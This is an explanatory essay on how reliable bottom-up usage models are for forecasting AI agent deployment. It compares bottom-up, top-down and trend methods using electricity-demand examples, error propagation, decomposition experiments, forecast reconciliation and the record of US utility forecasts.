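# How reliable are bottom-up usage models for forecasting the deployment of AI agents?

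## Three ways to forecast use, and how forecasts are scored

A usage forecast estimates how much of something people will use in the future, whether kilowatt-hours of electricity, gigabytes of internet traffic or hours of work by software. Utilities use these forecasts to plan power stations, and network companies use them to plan cables. Forecasters now apply the same methods to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction between steps. The question is which method best predicts how widely and how quickly people and firms will use agents.

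Nearly all forecasts of use rely on three methods. A bottom-up model calculates a total by multiplying and adding component quantities, such as the number of devices, how much each device is used and the consumption per use. A top-down forecast starts from a measured or assumed total, such as national sales or the size of the labor force, and works down to the quantity being forecast. Trend extrapolation continues a past growth rate or fitted curve without modeling its causes.

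### One town, three forecasts

Suppose a town used 200 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity last year. One GWh is a million kilowatt-hours (kWh). The town council wants to know what annual use will be five years from now.

A bottom-up forecaster starts with what people plug in. Today 10,000 homes use 11,000 kWh each (110 GWh), 400 shops and offices use 100,000 kWh each (40 GWh), and one factory uses 50 GWh. In five years the forecaster expects 10,600 homes to use 10,500 kWh each (111.3 GWh), because they will have more efficient refrigerators and lamps. The forecaster also expects the shops and offices to use 95,000 kWh each (38 GWh) and the factory to use the same amount as today. Residents will also own 3,000 electric cars that use 3,000 kWh each (9 GWh). The total forecast is 208.3 GWh.

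A top-down forecast estimates the town's use as a share of the regional total, without data on individual houses. The regional utility sells 10,000 GWh a year and expects to sell 11,000 in five years. The town has long used 2% of the region's electricity, so the forecast is 220 GWh. Trend extrapolation requires even less information, only the town's own past use. That use has grown 3% a year and is now 200 GWh, so five more years at the same rate would bring it to 232 GWh.

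The bottom-up figure will be wrong if the forecaster forgot a category, such as heat pumps, or guessed badly about refrigerators. The top-down figure depends on the 2% share, which would jump if the factory doubled its output. The trend will hold only as long as whatever caused the past growth continues, and a forecaster can extrapolate it without knowing the cause.

Real forecasts mix the methods. The figure of 3,000 electric cars probably came from a trend in car sales. In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications and found that extrapolations often start from a bottom-up estimate, then quickly diverge from the bottom-up figures. Only one of the 46 publications worked top-down, which had the advantage of using real meter readings. But a metered total shows few of its components, so a forecaster has little to go on when the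 underlying technology changes. Bottom-up models include the components but depend on accurate counts of them. They need the installed base, meaning the number of devices still in operation after retirements, and for data centers much of that information is in market-research firms' private databases.

### The bottom-up identity

Every bottom-up model is a version of one equation:

total = sum over categories of (units × use per unit × consumption per use)

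For street lamps, the units are lamps, use per unit is the hours each lamp burns in a year, and consumption per use is the energy it draws in an hour. The equation is true by definition, so any error in the forecast must come from the numbers that go into it or from the list of categories.

The version for agents is:

total tokens = sum over kinds of user (users × tasks per user × tokens per task)

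A token is the unit of text, usually a short word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Inference, which means running a trained model to do work, is usually measured in tokens. Agents read far more tokens than they write, so a token count means little unless one knows which tokens it includes. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts a typical coding request to an agent at 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. Counting both gives a total 26 times as large as counting output alone.

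The same article contains a short chain of this kind. Epoch AI multiplied about 30 million software engineers worldwide by the 47% of developers who used AI daily in a 2025 survey, and then by 1 million to 25 million output tokens a day each, a range it inferred from reports about Meta and Apple. The result is roughly 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, and the whole spread comes from use per person. The chain uses tokens per engineer per day in place of tasks per user times tokens per task. That is a reasonable shortcut for a rough estimate of present use, but a worse basis for a forecast, because it doesn't separate engineers handing over more jobs from each job getting longer, and the two trends may not continue at the same pace.

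### What to count as deployment

Deployment here means agents in use, not ones a company has only built or announced. Counting them requires a rule for which systems qualify. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent as any system that takes in its surroundings and acts on them somewhat autonomously, uses tools to pursue specific goals, and adjusts when inputs or circumstances change. It reserves "agentic AI" for larger systems, generally several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective.

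Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, call existing definitions nebulous and set four working tests instead of choosing among them. A system must do most of a task without continuous user input; pursue a high-level goal, which in practice means making at least three tool calls on its own; be able to change things on a computer, not just converse; and handle under-specified instructions across a range of tasks. After adding tests for prominence and public availability, they kept 30 of 95 candidates. One web directory they consulted lists more than 600 "agentic" systems and products, so two counts of agents can differ greatly without either being mistaken.

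A forecaster must also choose whether to count accounts, agents running at a given moment, tasks, tokens, or hours of human work replaced. Suppose a firm has 1,000 agent accounts and 400 weekly users, who each give the agent 10 tasks a week. A year later it has 1,500 accounts and 900 weekly users, who each give it 20 tasks a week. The tasks are now smaller, so the average one saves 20 minutes of human work instead of 30. But the agent now reads whole project folders before it starts, so each task uses 500,000 tokens instead of 100,000 and takes the agent 8 minutes instead of 6.

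| Measure | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5× |
| Weekly users | 400 | 900 | 2.25× |
| Agents running at once (average over a 40-hour week) | 10 | 60 | 6× |
| Tasks per week | 4,000 | 18,000 | 4.5× |
| Tokens per week | 0.4 billion | 9 billion | 22.5× |
| Hours of work replaced per week | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3× |

A forecast of a tripling in "agent use" at this firm would be exactly right if use were measured in hours, but off by a factor of 7.5 if it were measured in tokens.

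Company reports show the same divergence. The business-software firm Salesforce (2026) reported in May that the tasks done by its agents had grown 111% in one quarter and the tokens it processed had grown 152%. If tasks kept growing at that pace, they would multiply about twentyfold in a year. Recurring revenue from Agentforce, its agent product, had roughly tripled in a year, growing 205%. Growth in chips also depends on the measure used. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and its capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times.

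Salesforce measures agent use in tasks, arguing that tokens do not show how much work an agent has completed. It defines a task as one discrete piece of work accomplished by an agent, but it also counts a processed prompt or a single tool call as a task, so one long job with forty tool calls could count forty times. The definition has also changed. In December 2026 the company cited 7.2 billion tasks for its latest quarter. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) noted that the company compared this with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period. Anyone who had forecast the old measure would have to convert the forecast before checking it.

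### Estimates, forecasts and scenarios

People use the same kind of model for three different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

One task is to estimate an existing total that nobody has measured. For example, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated OpenAI's then-current capacity in digital workers. A digital worker is an amount of AI output judged equal to one person's working day, on tasks that the AI can do. The estimate was about 7 million, with a very wide 90% range, from 400,000 to around 300 million.

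To forecast a later total, the modeler must also project every factor. In the literature that Mytton and Ashtine reviewed, most bottom-up figures describe years before the publication date, and the projections extend only a few years ahead. The ranges widen the further ahead they look, because past estimates can use recorded shipments while future ones need assumptions about efficiency and sales. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, report a bottom-up finding that data centers' electricity use rose only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, while extrapolations suggested that it may have doubled. This result supports bottom-up estimation, but it does not show that a bottom-up modeler in 2010 would have foreseen the 6%. Showing that requires a retrospective test, which compares a past forecast with what later happened.

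A scenario works out what would follow if something were true. The 2026 post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* assumes that AI does work equal to some fraction of the world's labor, then converts that work into tokens and the tokens into electricity. Its author originally assumed about 140 million tokens per human working day, but cut this to around 10 million after seeing data from real use. A fourteenfold revision of one input would be alarming in a forecast, but in a scenario it helps show which input matters most. The author describes the model as more an exploration than a forecast, and it could be scored only if the assumed amount of AI labor came about.

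### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the town's meters read 216 GWh when the five years are up.

| Forecast | GWh | Error in the level | Growth per year (actual: 1.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 208.3 | −3.6% | 0.8% |
| Top-down | 220 | +1.9% | 1.9% |
| Trend | 232 | +7.3% | 3.0% |
| No change | 200 | −7.4% | 0% |

The error in the level is the forecast minus the outcome, as a percentage of the outcome. The average of these errors over many forecasts, ignoring signs, is the mean absolute percentage error, which *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) describes as the most common score for single-number forecasts of electricity load. When a quantity changes slowly, this error can be small even if the forecast misses much of the growth, which is what matters to a utility deciding whether to build a new line. The bottom-up forecaster missed the level by less than 4% but predicted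 only about half of the growth, 8.3 GWh out of 16.

The last row is a benchmark. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that a relative measure divides a method's error by the error of a simple alternative, so a result below 1 means the method did better. Measured against "no change", the bottom-up model scores 0.48 and the trend 0.99, so the trend was barely more accurate than assuming no change. But one outcome in one town is weak evidence, and relative measures become unstable when they are based on a single forecast. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, adds that methods should be tested against reasonable alternatives in the situations where people will rely on them. For agents, that means testing forecasts made years ahead about a technology that is changing fast, and accuracy at predicting electricity load a few days ahead does little to show that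 a method can do this.

A large set of forecasts can also show bias, a tendency to miss in the same direction. If a utility's forecasts are too high eighteen times out of twenty, its planners should adjust new ones downward. The average size of the errors doesn't show bias, because it ignores whether each forecast was too high or too low.

When a forecast gives a range, it should also be checked for how often outcomes fall inside that range. *Forecasting the daily demand for emergency medical ambulances in England and Wales* found that its 80% ranges contained about 85% of outcomes and its 95% ranges about 96.5%, so the ranges were slightly too wide. Very wide ranges pass this check easily but can be of little use. Epoch AI's range for digital workers spans a factor of 750, which is too wide for planning a power station even if the true number lies inside it. Some scores therefore reward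 ranges for being narrow as well as for containing the outcome.

Percentage errors are misleading when a quantity grows fast. Suppose the world processes 100 trillion tokens in a day. A forecast of 10 trillion has an error of −90% and a forecast of 1,000 trillion an error of +900%, although each is wrong by a factor of ten. Because the error is limited to 100% for forecasts that are too low but has no limit for those that are too high, choosing between methods by mean absolute percentage error favors the ones that predict too little, as Tofallis (2015) explains in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*. Scoring the logarithm of forecast divided by outcome avoids this problem. In base ten, the two token forecasts then get −1 and +1. *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* derives two summary scores from this ratio, one for the typical size of the error and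 one that keeps the sign and so shows bias. In plain words, it is enough to give the factor, as in "too low by a factor of ten".

If the growth rate is known, an error expressed as a factor can also be expressed as time. Epoch AI found that proxies for token demand were growing about tenfold a year, and that inference capacity, the number of tokens that existing chips could process in a given time, was growing 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, a forecast that is off by a factor of two is off by less than four months for demand and about seven months for capacity. In the town, where use grows 1.6% a year, it would be off by about 45 years.

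"How widely" and "how quickly" are therefore separate questions about agents. "How widely" means the level of use at a given date, which is best expressed as a share of people, firms, or working hours. Unlike token counts, these shares cannot exceed 100%. "How quickly" means when use reaches a given level, and a forecaster can misjudge the number of tokens badly but still get the date right to within a few months.

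## Why adding up parts can improve or worsen a forecast

Splitting a total into parts replaces one hard guess with several that may be easier. The forecast then contains the errors of every part, so its accuracy depends on how large those errors are and whether they cancel or build up.

### How errors combine

Take a forecast that multiplies several factors, such as users, tasks per user and tokens per task. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

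T = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

ln T = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln xₙ

Variance measures uncertainty as the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring a sum of two terms gives (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, and the same step with n terms gives:

Var(ln T) = sum of all Var(ln xᵢ) + 2 × sum over all pairs of Cov(ln xᵢ, ln xⱼ)

The covariance of two factors is zero if their errors are unrelated, positive if the factors tend to be too high or too low together, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low.

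Suppose a forecast multiplies five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5. This means the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm is ln 1.5, or 0.405, so the true value lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate times 1.5 about two-thirds of the time. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the product has a variance of 5 × 0.405² and a standard deviation of 0.91, so the forecast is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, that factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between every pair raises it from 2.5 to 3.4.

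A forecaster can use this to decide whether to split an estimate into parts. If a direct guess at the total is uncertain by a factor of 5, multiplying five independent estimates will be more accurate as long as each is uncertain by less than a factor of about 2. If the five estimates tend to be too high or too low together, each must be uncertain by less than a factor of about 1.4.

One very uncertain factor can also make the whole estimate unreliable, even if the others are well known. If four factors are each uncertain by 1.5 and a fifth is uncertain by 10, the total is uncertain by a factor of 11.5. Knowing the other four exactly would only reduce that to 10.

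Adding categories is safer than multiplying factors. If a total consists of 25 equal categories, each typically off by 50%, independent errors largely cancel and the total is typically off by only 10%. But if every category is 50% too high, the total is also 50% too high.

### When the growth rate is wrong

Extrapolating a trend requires estimating only one number, the growth rate, but an error in that number compounds. If a forecaster assumes that token use will grow tenfold a year and it grows fivefold, the forecast is too high by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two years and 8 after three.

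A bottom-up model that merely extrapolates each factor gives the same forecast as extrapolating the total. If the share of developers who use agents doubled last year and tokens per user grew 2.5-fold, both methods predict fivefold growth a year. Splitting the total into factors helps only when the forecaster knows something about a factor that its past growth doesn't reveal. For example, if 47% of developers already use agents, that share can grow only 2.1-fold before it reaches 100%. Over two years, extrapolating the total gives 25-fold growth, while the model with this ceiling gives at most 13-fold.

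### Four faults that more detail does not cure

A missing category makes a forecast too low however carefully the forecaster counts the rest. In the town described earlier, the bottom-up forecast was 208.3 GWh and metered use was 216 GWh. If 1,925 homes had replaced their gas boilers with heat pumps using 4,000 kWh a year each, the heat pumps would account for the whole 7.7 GWh gap. Sorting the town's refrigerators by age and size would not have reduced it.

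Adding categories creates the opposite risk of counting the same thing twice. In *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting*, a report for electricity planners, Giraldez, Mandelman and colleagues (2025) warn that this can happen when planners add known new customers, such as data centers, to a growth forecast based on economic indicators. If the economic forecast already includes 3 GWh for new businesses and the planner adds a 3 GWh warehouse from the list of connection requests, the total may be 3 GWh too high.

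A bottom-up forecast goes wrong when the unit being counted changes but the rate per unit is not updated. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects 2 million jobs to be running at once, each handled by one agent that uses 100,000 tokens a day, for a daily total of 200 billion tokens. Software makers then redesign their products so that a lead agent shares each job with four helpers, which raises the official count to 10 million agents. The work and the total tokens stay the same, but multiplying the new count by the old 100,000 gives a trillion tokens, five times too many. Counts of AI chips have the same weakness, because manufacturers can put several pieces of silicon in one package.

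People may also use more of something when its price falls, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose a worker gives an agent 10 tasks a day at 100,000 tokens each, for a total of 1 million tokens. A forecaster correctly expects better software to halve the tokens per task and predicts 500,000 tokens a day. But each task now costs half as much, so the worker finds 30 tasks a day worth handing over and uses 1.5 million tokens. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3. A forecaster who expected no change would have been too low by a factor of only 1.5, so adding one correct detail made the forecast worse.

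Factors taken from the same source tend to share its errors. If a forecaster takes users, tasks per user and tokens per task from one company's report, and the company's optimism led it to report each figure at 1.5 times its true value, the product will be about 3.4 times too large. In the five-factor example, taking three factors from a source that errs in the same direction on all of them raises the total's uncertainty from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.8. A second forecaster who uses the same report will get a similar answer, but their agreement won't be evidence that either is right.

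### Experiments on splitting an estimate

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested whether people estimate a quantity better when they break it into parts. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students up to five questions, such as how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970. About half of the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those families with Polaroids, the packs used per owner and the share of packs that were color film. Bottom-up models of AI usage follow much the same chain, from users to tasks per user to tokens per task.

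The researchers measured each answer's error as the factor by which it differed from the true value. Splitting a question into parts gave worse answers in only one of 13 comparisons, and it helped most where the students knew least. For the number of American families, both methods were off by a factor of about 1.3. For pounds of tobacco produced, 64% of direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of answers built from parts.

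Nineteen years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found a limit to this in *Judgmental Decomposition*. They randomly assigned 280 people to direct or split versions of ten problems and collected 1,078 estimates. Six of the answers had seven or more digits, and the other four had at most four.

| Problem | Direct: off by a factor of | Split: off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
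| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of U.S. presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the U.S. per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting the estimate into parts helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones. The median error fell from a factor of about 27 to about 8.5 for the large numbers, and rose from about 3.4 to 10.5 for the small ones. The paper gives the gain for large numbers as approximately 20-fold, but that figure comes from subtracting one error factor from another. Dividing the medians gives a gain of about threefold.

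The failure on the question about Argentine immigrants fits the algebra, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer itself, and their errors were not independent. The wheat question met the conditions for success because its answer was large and unfamiliar, and its parts were easier to estimate than the whole. People who split questions into parts were also overconfident, expecting 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth when only 9% were.

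MacGregor's 2001 review of this research, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting an estimate into parts only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It adds that multiplied factors are especially sensitive to correlated errors. Armstrong and Green report in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* that MacGregor found decomposition reduced error by an average of 42% across three studies.

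These results support a bottom-up approach to agents in one respect, because the world's daily token use is a huge and unfamiliar number. But the parts may not be easier to estimate. In the scenario discussed earlier, the figure for tokens per working day had to be cut by a factor of 14 once real data arrived. The experiments also tested people without reference books on quantities that already existed. A professional forecaster can look up some inputs, such as population, but not the number of tasks people will give agents in 2029.

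There is less evidence from actual forecasts. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005) made 800 forecasts of 12 annual series, splitting each series into parts driven by opposing forces. Road deaths, for example, are miles driven, which grow, times deaths per mile, which fall as cars and roads get safer. Extrapolating the two separately and multiplying them is better than extrapolating total deaths, which may rise or fall depending on which force is currently stronger. Splitting cut the errors by more than half in nine series and made little difference in the other three. Armstrong took part in most of this research, so the evidence would be stronger if more independent groups had repeated it.

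Armstrong and Green also describe a well-known success. In 1955 the Port of New York Authority divided air travelers into 290 types by traits such as age, occupation and income, and forecast 90 million trips for 1965. The actual number was within 3% of that. But one accurate forecast could be luck, and the method was partly top-down, because the analysts started from an official projection of the number of travelers and divided it among the types.

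### Fitting models to the parts or to the total

Economists have argued about the same choice for models fitted to past data. To forecast an industry's investment, they can fit an equation to the industry's total, or fit one to each firm and add up the results. Many economists assumed that the detailed version must be better. Robert Solow called this belief "one of the deep-seated prejudices of the economics profession", as quoted in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009).

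Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued in 1960 that data on the parts contain more errors, so a forecast made from the total may be more accurate. Misclassification is one such error. Suppose a company handles 100 units of traffic, 80 from its chatbot and 20 from its agents, then relabels 10 units of chatbot traffic as agent traffic. Agent use appears to grow 50%, although actual use hasn't changed. Anyone who extrapolates the two parts will wrongly predict a boom in agent use, while the total correctly stays flat.

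In the late 1960s, Guy Orcutt and colleagues made the opposing argument that adding up the parts before fitting a model throws away information. *Should Aggregation Prior to Estimation Be the Rule?* (1969) supports using detailed data even when the parts behave differently from one another. Suppose 90 units of demand are flat and another 10 are doubling every year. The total grew only 5% last year, and at that rate it will go from 100 to 129 in five years. Extrapolating the parts separately gives 90 + 320 = 410. If the doubling continues, only the detailed forecast will be right. But if the doubling stops after two years, the true total will be 130, so the detailed forecast will be about three times too high and the forecast from the total will be almost exactly right.

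Neither adding up forecasts of the parts nor forecasting the total directly has proved better in general. *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models* (Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse, 1989) extended Grunfeld and Griliches's test for choosing between the two approaches to account for covariances, which also determine the result in the five-factor example. The literature survey in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) lists several practical comparisons that favored bottom-up forecasts, including sales and profits at 96 firms, telephone demand, and economic growth in 18 countries. It also cites a 1988 analysis that favored bottom-up forecasts except when the lowest-level data are missing or unreliable.

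Forecasting the parts and adding them up makes sense when each part has a decent record of its own and the parts are changing for different reasons. Forecasting the total directly makes more sense when the total is well measured and the breakdown is noisy, recent or subject to relabeling. Agents fit each description only in part. Their use is growing for reasons that do not apply to ordinary chatbots, but their records are short, and companies revise their definitions, as Salesforce did when it restated an earlier count of tasks.

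### Reconciling the two

A forecaster can use both a direct forecast of the total and forecasts of its parts. Hyndman and colleagues forecast every level separately, including the total and each part, and then adjust all the forecasts so that they add up. In the simplest version, with one total and n parts, they subtract the sum of the part forecasts from the total forecast, divide the difference by n + 1, and add the result to each part.

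In the town example, the top-down forecast was 220 GWh and the four parts added up to 208.3, a gap of 11.7. Adding a fifth of that gap, 2.34, to each part raises homes from 111.3 to 113.6, shops and offices from 38 to 40.3, the factory from 50 to 52.3 and electric cars from 9 to 11.3. The new total is 217.7, closer to the top-down forecast than to the bottom-up one.

Hyndman and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated sets of 15 related series. For the total, the average error was 56.4 with a top-down forecast, 52.2 with a bottom-up one and 47.6 with the combination. They then forecast, up to eight quarters ahead, how many nights Australians would spend traveling within their country. They divided these nights into 56 series at the smallest level, by purpose of travel, state or territory, and whether people stayed in the capital city.

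| Average error, Australian travel | Top-down | Bottom-up | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total, one quarter ahead | 6.3% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| National total, eight quarters ahead | 6.9% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| National total, average of all eight | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| The 56 smallest parts, average of all eight | 50.5% | 41.7% | 45.2% |

The choice of method made little difference to the accuracy of forecasts for the national total. Bottom-up was the most accurate method one quarter ahead but the least accurate two years ahead, so a good short-range record doesn't guarantee a good long-range one. It was clearly more accurate than top-down for the small parts, which matters when forecasting where travelers will go. The combination was never far behind, but it wasn't generally better than the other methods, as the paper claims it is.

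The equal adjustment is crude. In the town, it raises the forecast for electric cars by 26% and the forecast for homes by only 2%. *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization* (Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman, 2019) introduced a method called MinT, which chooses the adjustments that minimize the total variance of the errors. It generally adjusts less reliable forecasts more. MinT needs the variances and covariances of the errors. Forecasters usually estimate these from how well their models fitted past data, as *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) explains, but there is little past data on agents.

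Without that record, a forecaster can still learn from a gap between the sum of the parts and a separate forecast of the total. Giraldez and colleagues describe a case in California where local utilities' forecasts added up to far more demand in the early years than the state's own forecast for the same area. Either the utilities were about to build too much or the state was about to run short, and planners could look for the cause of the gap before anyone knew which forecast was wrong.

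Agreement between the total and the sum of the parts is less informative than a mismatch. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) shows that MinT changes a forecast only when the two differ. If the regional utility and the town's forecaster had both overlooked heat pumps and both forecast 208.3 GWh, the reconciled forecast would also have been 208.3 GWh.

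## Electricity demand: what utility forecasts show

Electricity demand has the longest record for testing bottom-up models. American utilities have published forecasts for decades, using detailed models, simple trends and mixtures of the two, and these forecasts can be compared with metered use. Most of the large errors were overestimates, and the detailed models often made them too.

### How utilities model demand

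Forecasters call a bottom-up model of electricity demand an end-use model, because it adds up the things people use electricity for, such as cooling, lighting and refrigeration. For each one, it multiplies appliance ownership by energy per appliance and by a measure of behavior. Suppose 60% of a town's 10,000 homes have an air conditioner that draws 2 kilowatts and runs for 900 hours a year:

10,000 × 0.6 × 2 × 900 = 10.8 million kWh

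The forecaster then changes each factor separately. If 90% of homes will have air conditioning in ten years, but newer units will cut the average draw to 1.6 kilowatts, cooling will use about 13 million kWh, a rise of 20%. With the growth in ownership alone, the rise would be 50%.

Real models have many more categories. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) describes one by the utility PacifiCorp that covered 14 household uses and seven uses in each of 12 kinds of business. According to *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting*, by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), collecting this much data is slow and expensive, but the models readily reflect changes in what drives consumption.

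A regression model needs no appliances. It fits an equation to past data, for example:

ln(use per home) = a + b × ln(income) + c × ln(price) + d × (cooling degree days)

Cooling degree days measure hot weather. A day that averages 10 degrees above a base temperature, usually 65°F, adds 10 to the year's total. The coefficients b and c are elasticities, the percentage change in use when income or price rises by 1%. Nevada Power's 2012 plan used 0.2 for income and −0.15 for price, so if both rose by 10%, use per home would rise by about 2% − 1.5% = 0.5%. The forecaster has to supply future incomes and prices, and assumes that people will respond to them as they did in the past.

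Statistically adjusted end-use models join the two approaches. The forecaster builds an index for heating, one for cooling and one for everything else, using appliance ownership, efficiency, weather, price and income. A regression then fits these indexes to customers' actual consumption:

use per home = b₁ × heating + b₂ × cooling + b₃ × other

If the engineers' estimates are right, each coefficient will be close to 1. If people run their air conditioners only 80% as much as the engineers assumed, b₂ will be about 0.8 and the cooling forecast will shrink in proportion. The regression can correct a wrong estimate of present use, but it can't fix a wrong guess about future incomes. Whichever model it uses, a utility must also multiply use per home by the number of homes, which it often gets from someone else's forecast of population and the economy.

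### The overestimates of the 1970s and 1980s

From the 1950s through the 1970s, US electricity demand often grew by more than 5% a year, according to Utility Dive, a trade news site. Utilities expected this to continue. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, collected their forecasts every year. NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives the growth they expected over the following ten years:

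| Year of forecast | 1977 | 1980 | 1983 | 1986 | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth per year | 5.7% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

Electricity demand grew by about 3% a year in the 1980s. A forecast of 5.7% annual growth would therefore have overestimated demand by about 30% after ten years.

In 1985 Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck found that NERC's national forecasts from the 1970s had been systematically too high, according to Carvallo and colleagues. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) report in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* that utilities lowered the expected growth rate every year, but it was still too high. These reductions make the successive forecasts spread out like a fan on a chart.

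*NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts made from 1974 to 1983, suggests two causes for the errors. The economy grew more slowly than utilities expected, and either high electricity prices lasted longer or customers responded to them more strongly than expected. NREL also cites new efficiency standards and factories that began generating their own power. Adding up many utilities' forecasts did not cancel the errors, because the slowdown and the price rises affected the whole country.

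By about 1990, utilities had gone from overestimating demand growth to underestimating it. They had cut their expected growth to 1.9%, but demand grew faster, and they raised their forecasts slightly. Lowering these forecasts to correct for the overestimates of the 1970s would have made them less accurate.

Forecasts of total energy use in 2000 were also much too high. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared several of them with actual use, which was 103 exajoules (one exajoule is about 278 billion kWh).

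| Forecast for 2000 | Method | Exajoules | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends in many parts, plus judgment | 141 | 37% |
| Dupree and West, before the 1973 oil embargo | Trend | 201 | 95% |
| Dupree, 1975 | Trend, revised for higher prices and new policies | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Regression | 168 | 63% |

Dupree and West relied on a link between energy use and economic output that had held for decades. After the embargo, Americans began using energy more efficiently and the link no longer held. Hudson and Jorgenson made their forecast six years after the embargo and were roughly right about oil and electricity prices in 2000, but still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Models of this type correctly forecast energy use in 2000 only if the forecaster assumed prices several times higher than the real ones, because the equations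 did not allow for technology that would save energy without such high prices.

The 1963 forecast was the oldest and came closest, but partly by luck, which weakens it as evidence for building a total from parts. Energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and more slowly after the embargo, so the forecast was almost exactly right for 1980 and then increasingly too high.

A better case for end-use models comes from California. By the late 1970s, nearly every home in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so the California Energy Commission reasoned that cooling could not keep adding to demand as it had before, and correctly forecast that growth in electricity use would slow. Craig and colleagues point out that the forecast could have been wrong if people had started cooling their homes more or building larger ones, because a limit on ownership does not limit use per owner. Forecasts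 that rely on a ceiling on the share of developers who use agents have the same weakness, because tokens per developer can keep rising.

However, one success chosen as an illustration isn't a test of the method, and Koomey worked in a research group devoted to end-use forecasting. The paper also criticizes end-use forecasters for sometimes expecting too much of new devices, or focusing on small improvements and missing larger changes.

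### Tests against simpler methods

Researchers in the 1980s made more systematic comparisons. Huss (1985), in *Comparative analysis of company forecasts and advanced time series techniques*, compared utilities' own forecasts with advanced forms of trend extrapolation. *Load forecasting for electric utilities*, an Ohio State University dissertation, reports a similar comparison with five such methods. The utilities' forecasts did extremely well two years ahead but worse at longer horizons. A combination of methods was the most accurate overall.

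One likely reason is that a utility knows things about the next two years that past sales don't show, such as which factories are under construction. That advantage ends when the forecast extends beyond the projects already under way.

The dissertation also found that accuracy depended on the type of customer. End-use models did particularly well for homes, and customer surveys worked well for short-term industrial forecasts. This is some of the best direct evidence for bottom-up forecasting of electricity demand. But homes suit the method unusually well, because they contain similar, long-lasting appliances that can be counted in surveys.

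Regression had a weaker record. Huss's analysis of forecasts from 1972 to 1982, quoted by Craig and colleagues, found that it did no better than trend extrapolation or judgment for any type of customer. Two oil shocks in that decade made regression harder by changing how people responded to prices, but they also disrupted the trends that extrapolation relies on.

Trend methods also vary in accuracy. In a test on Hawaii's electricity use, *Accuracy of electric power consumption forecasts generated by alternative methods* found that projecting the average past growth rate did poorly. The most accurate method was quadratic exponential smoothing, which gives recent years more weight and lets the growth rate change. A detailed regression model did reasonably well, but such a model can forecast well only if its inputs are also predicted well. The ranking may not hold outside Hawaii, but the result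 shows that trend extrapolation can be the worst or the best method, depending on how quickly it responds to new data.

### The government's review of its own forecasts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes long-range projections from a model that combines end-use detail with price responses, and later compares them with what happened. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) finds that past editions of the Outlook overestimated total energy use. Actual use was roughly flat from the mid-2000s, even as the population grew.

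EIA gives two kinds of reason. The economy grew more slowly than the model assumed after the 2008 financial crisis, and activity shifted toward industries that use less energy. The main projection also assumes that current laws will not change. New laws have usually made the economy more energy-efficient, so this assumption tends to make the projection too high however well the model represents appliances. (It had the opposite effect on solar and wind power, because Congress repeatedly extended tax credits that the model let expire.)

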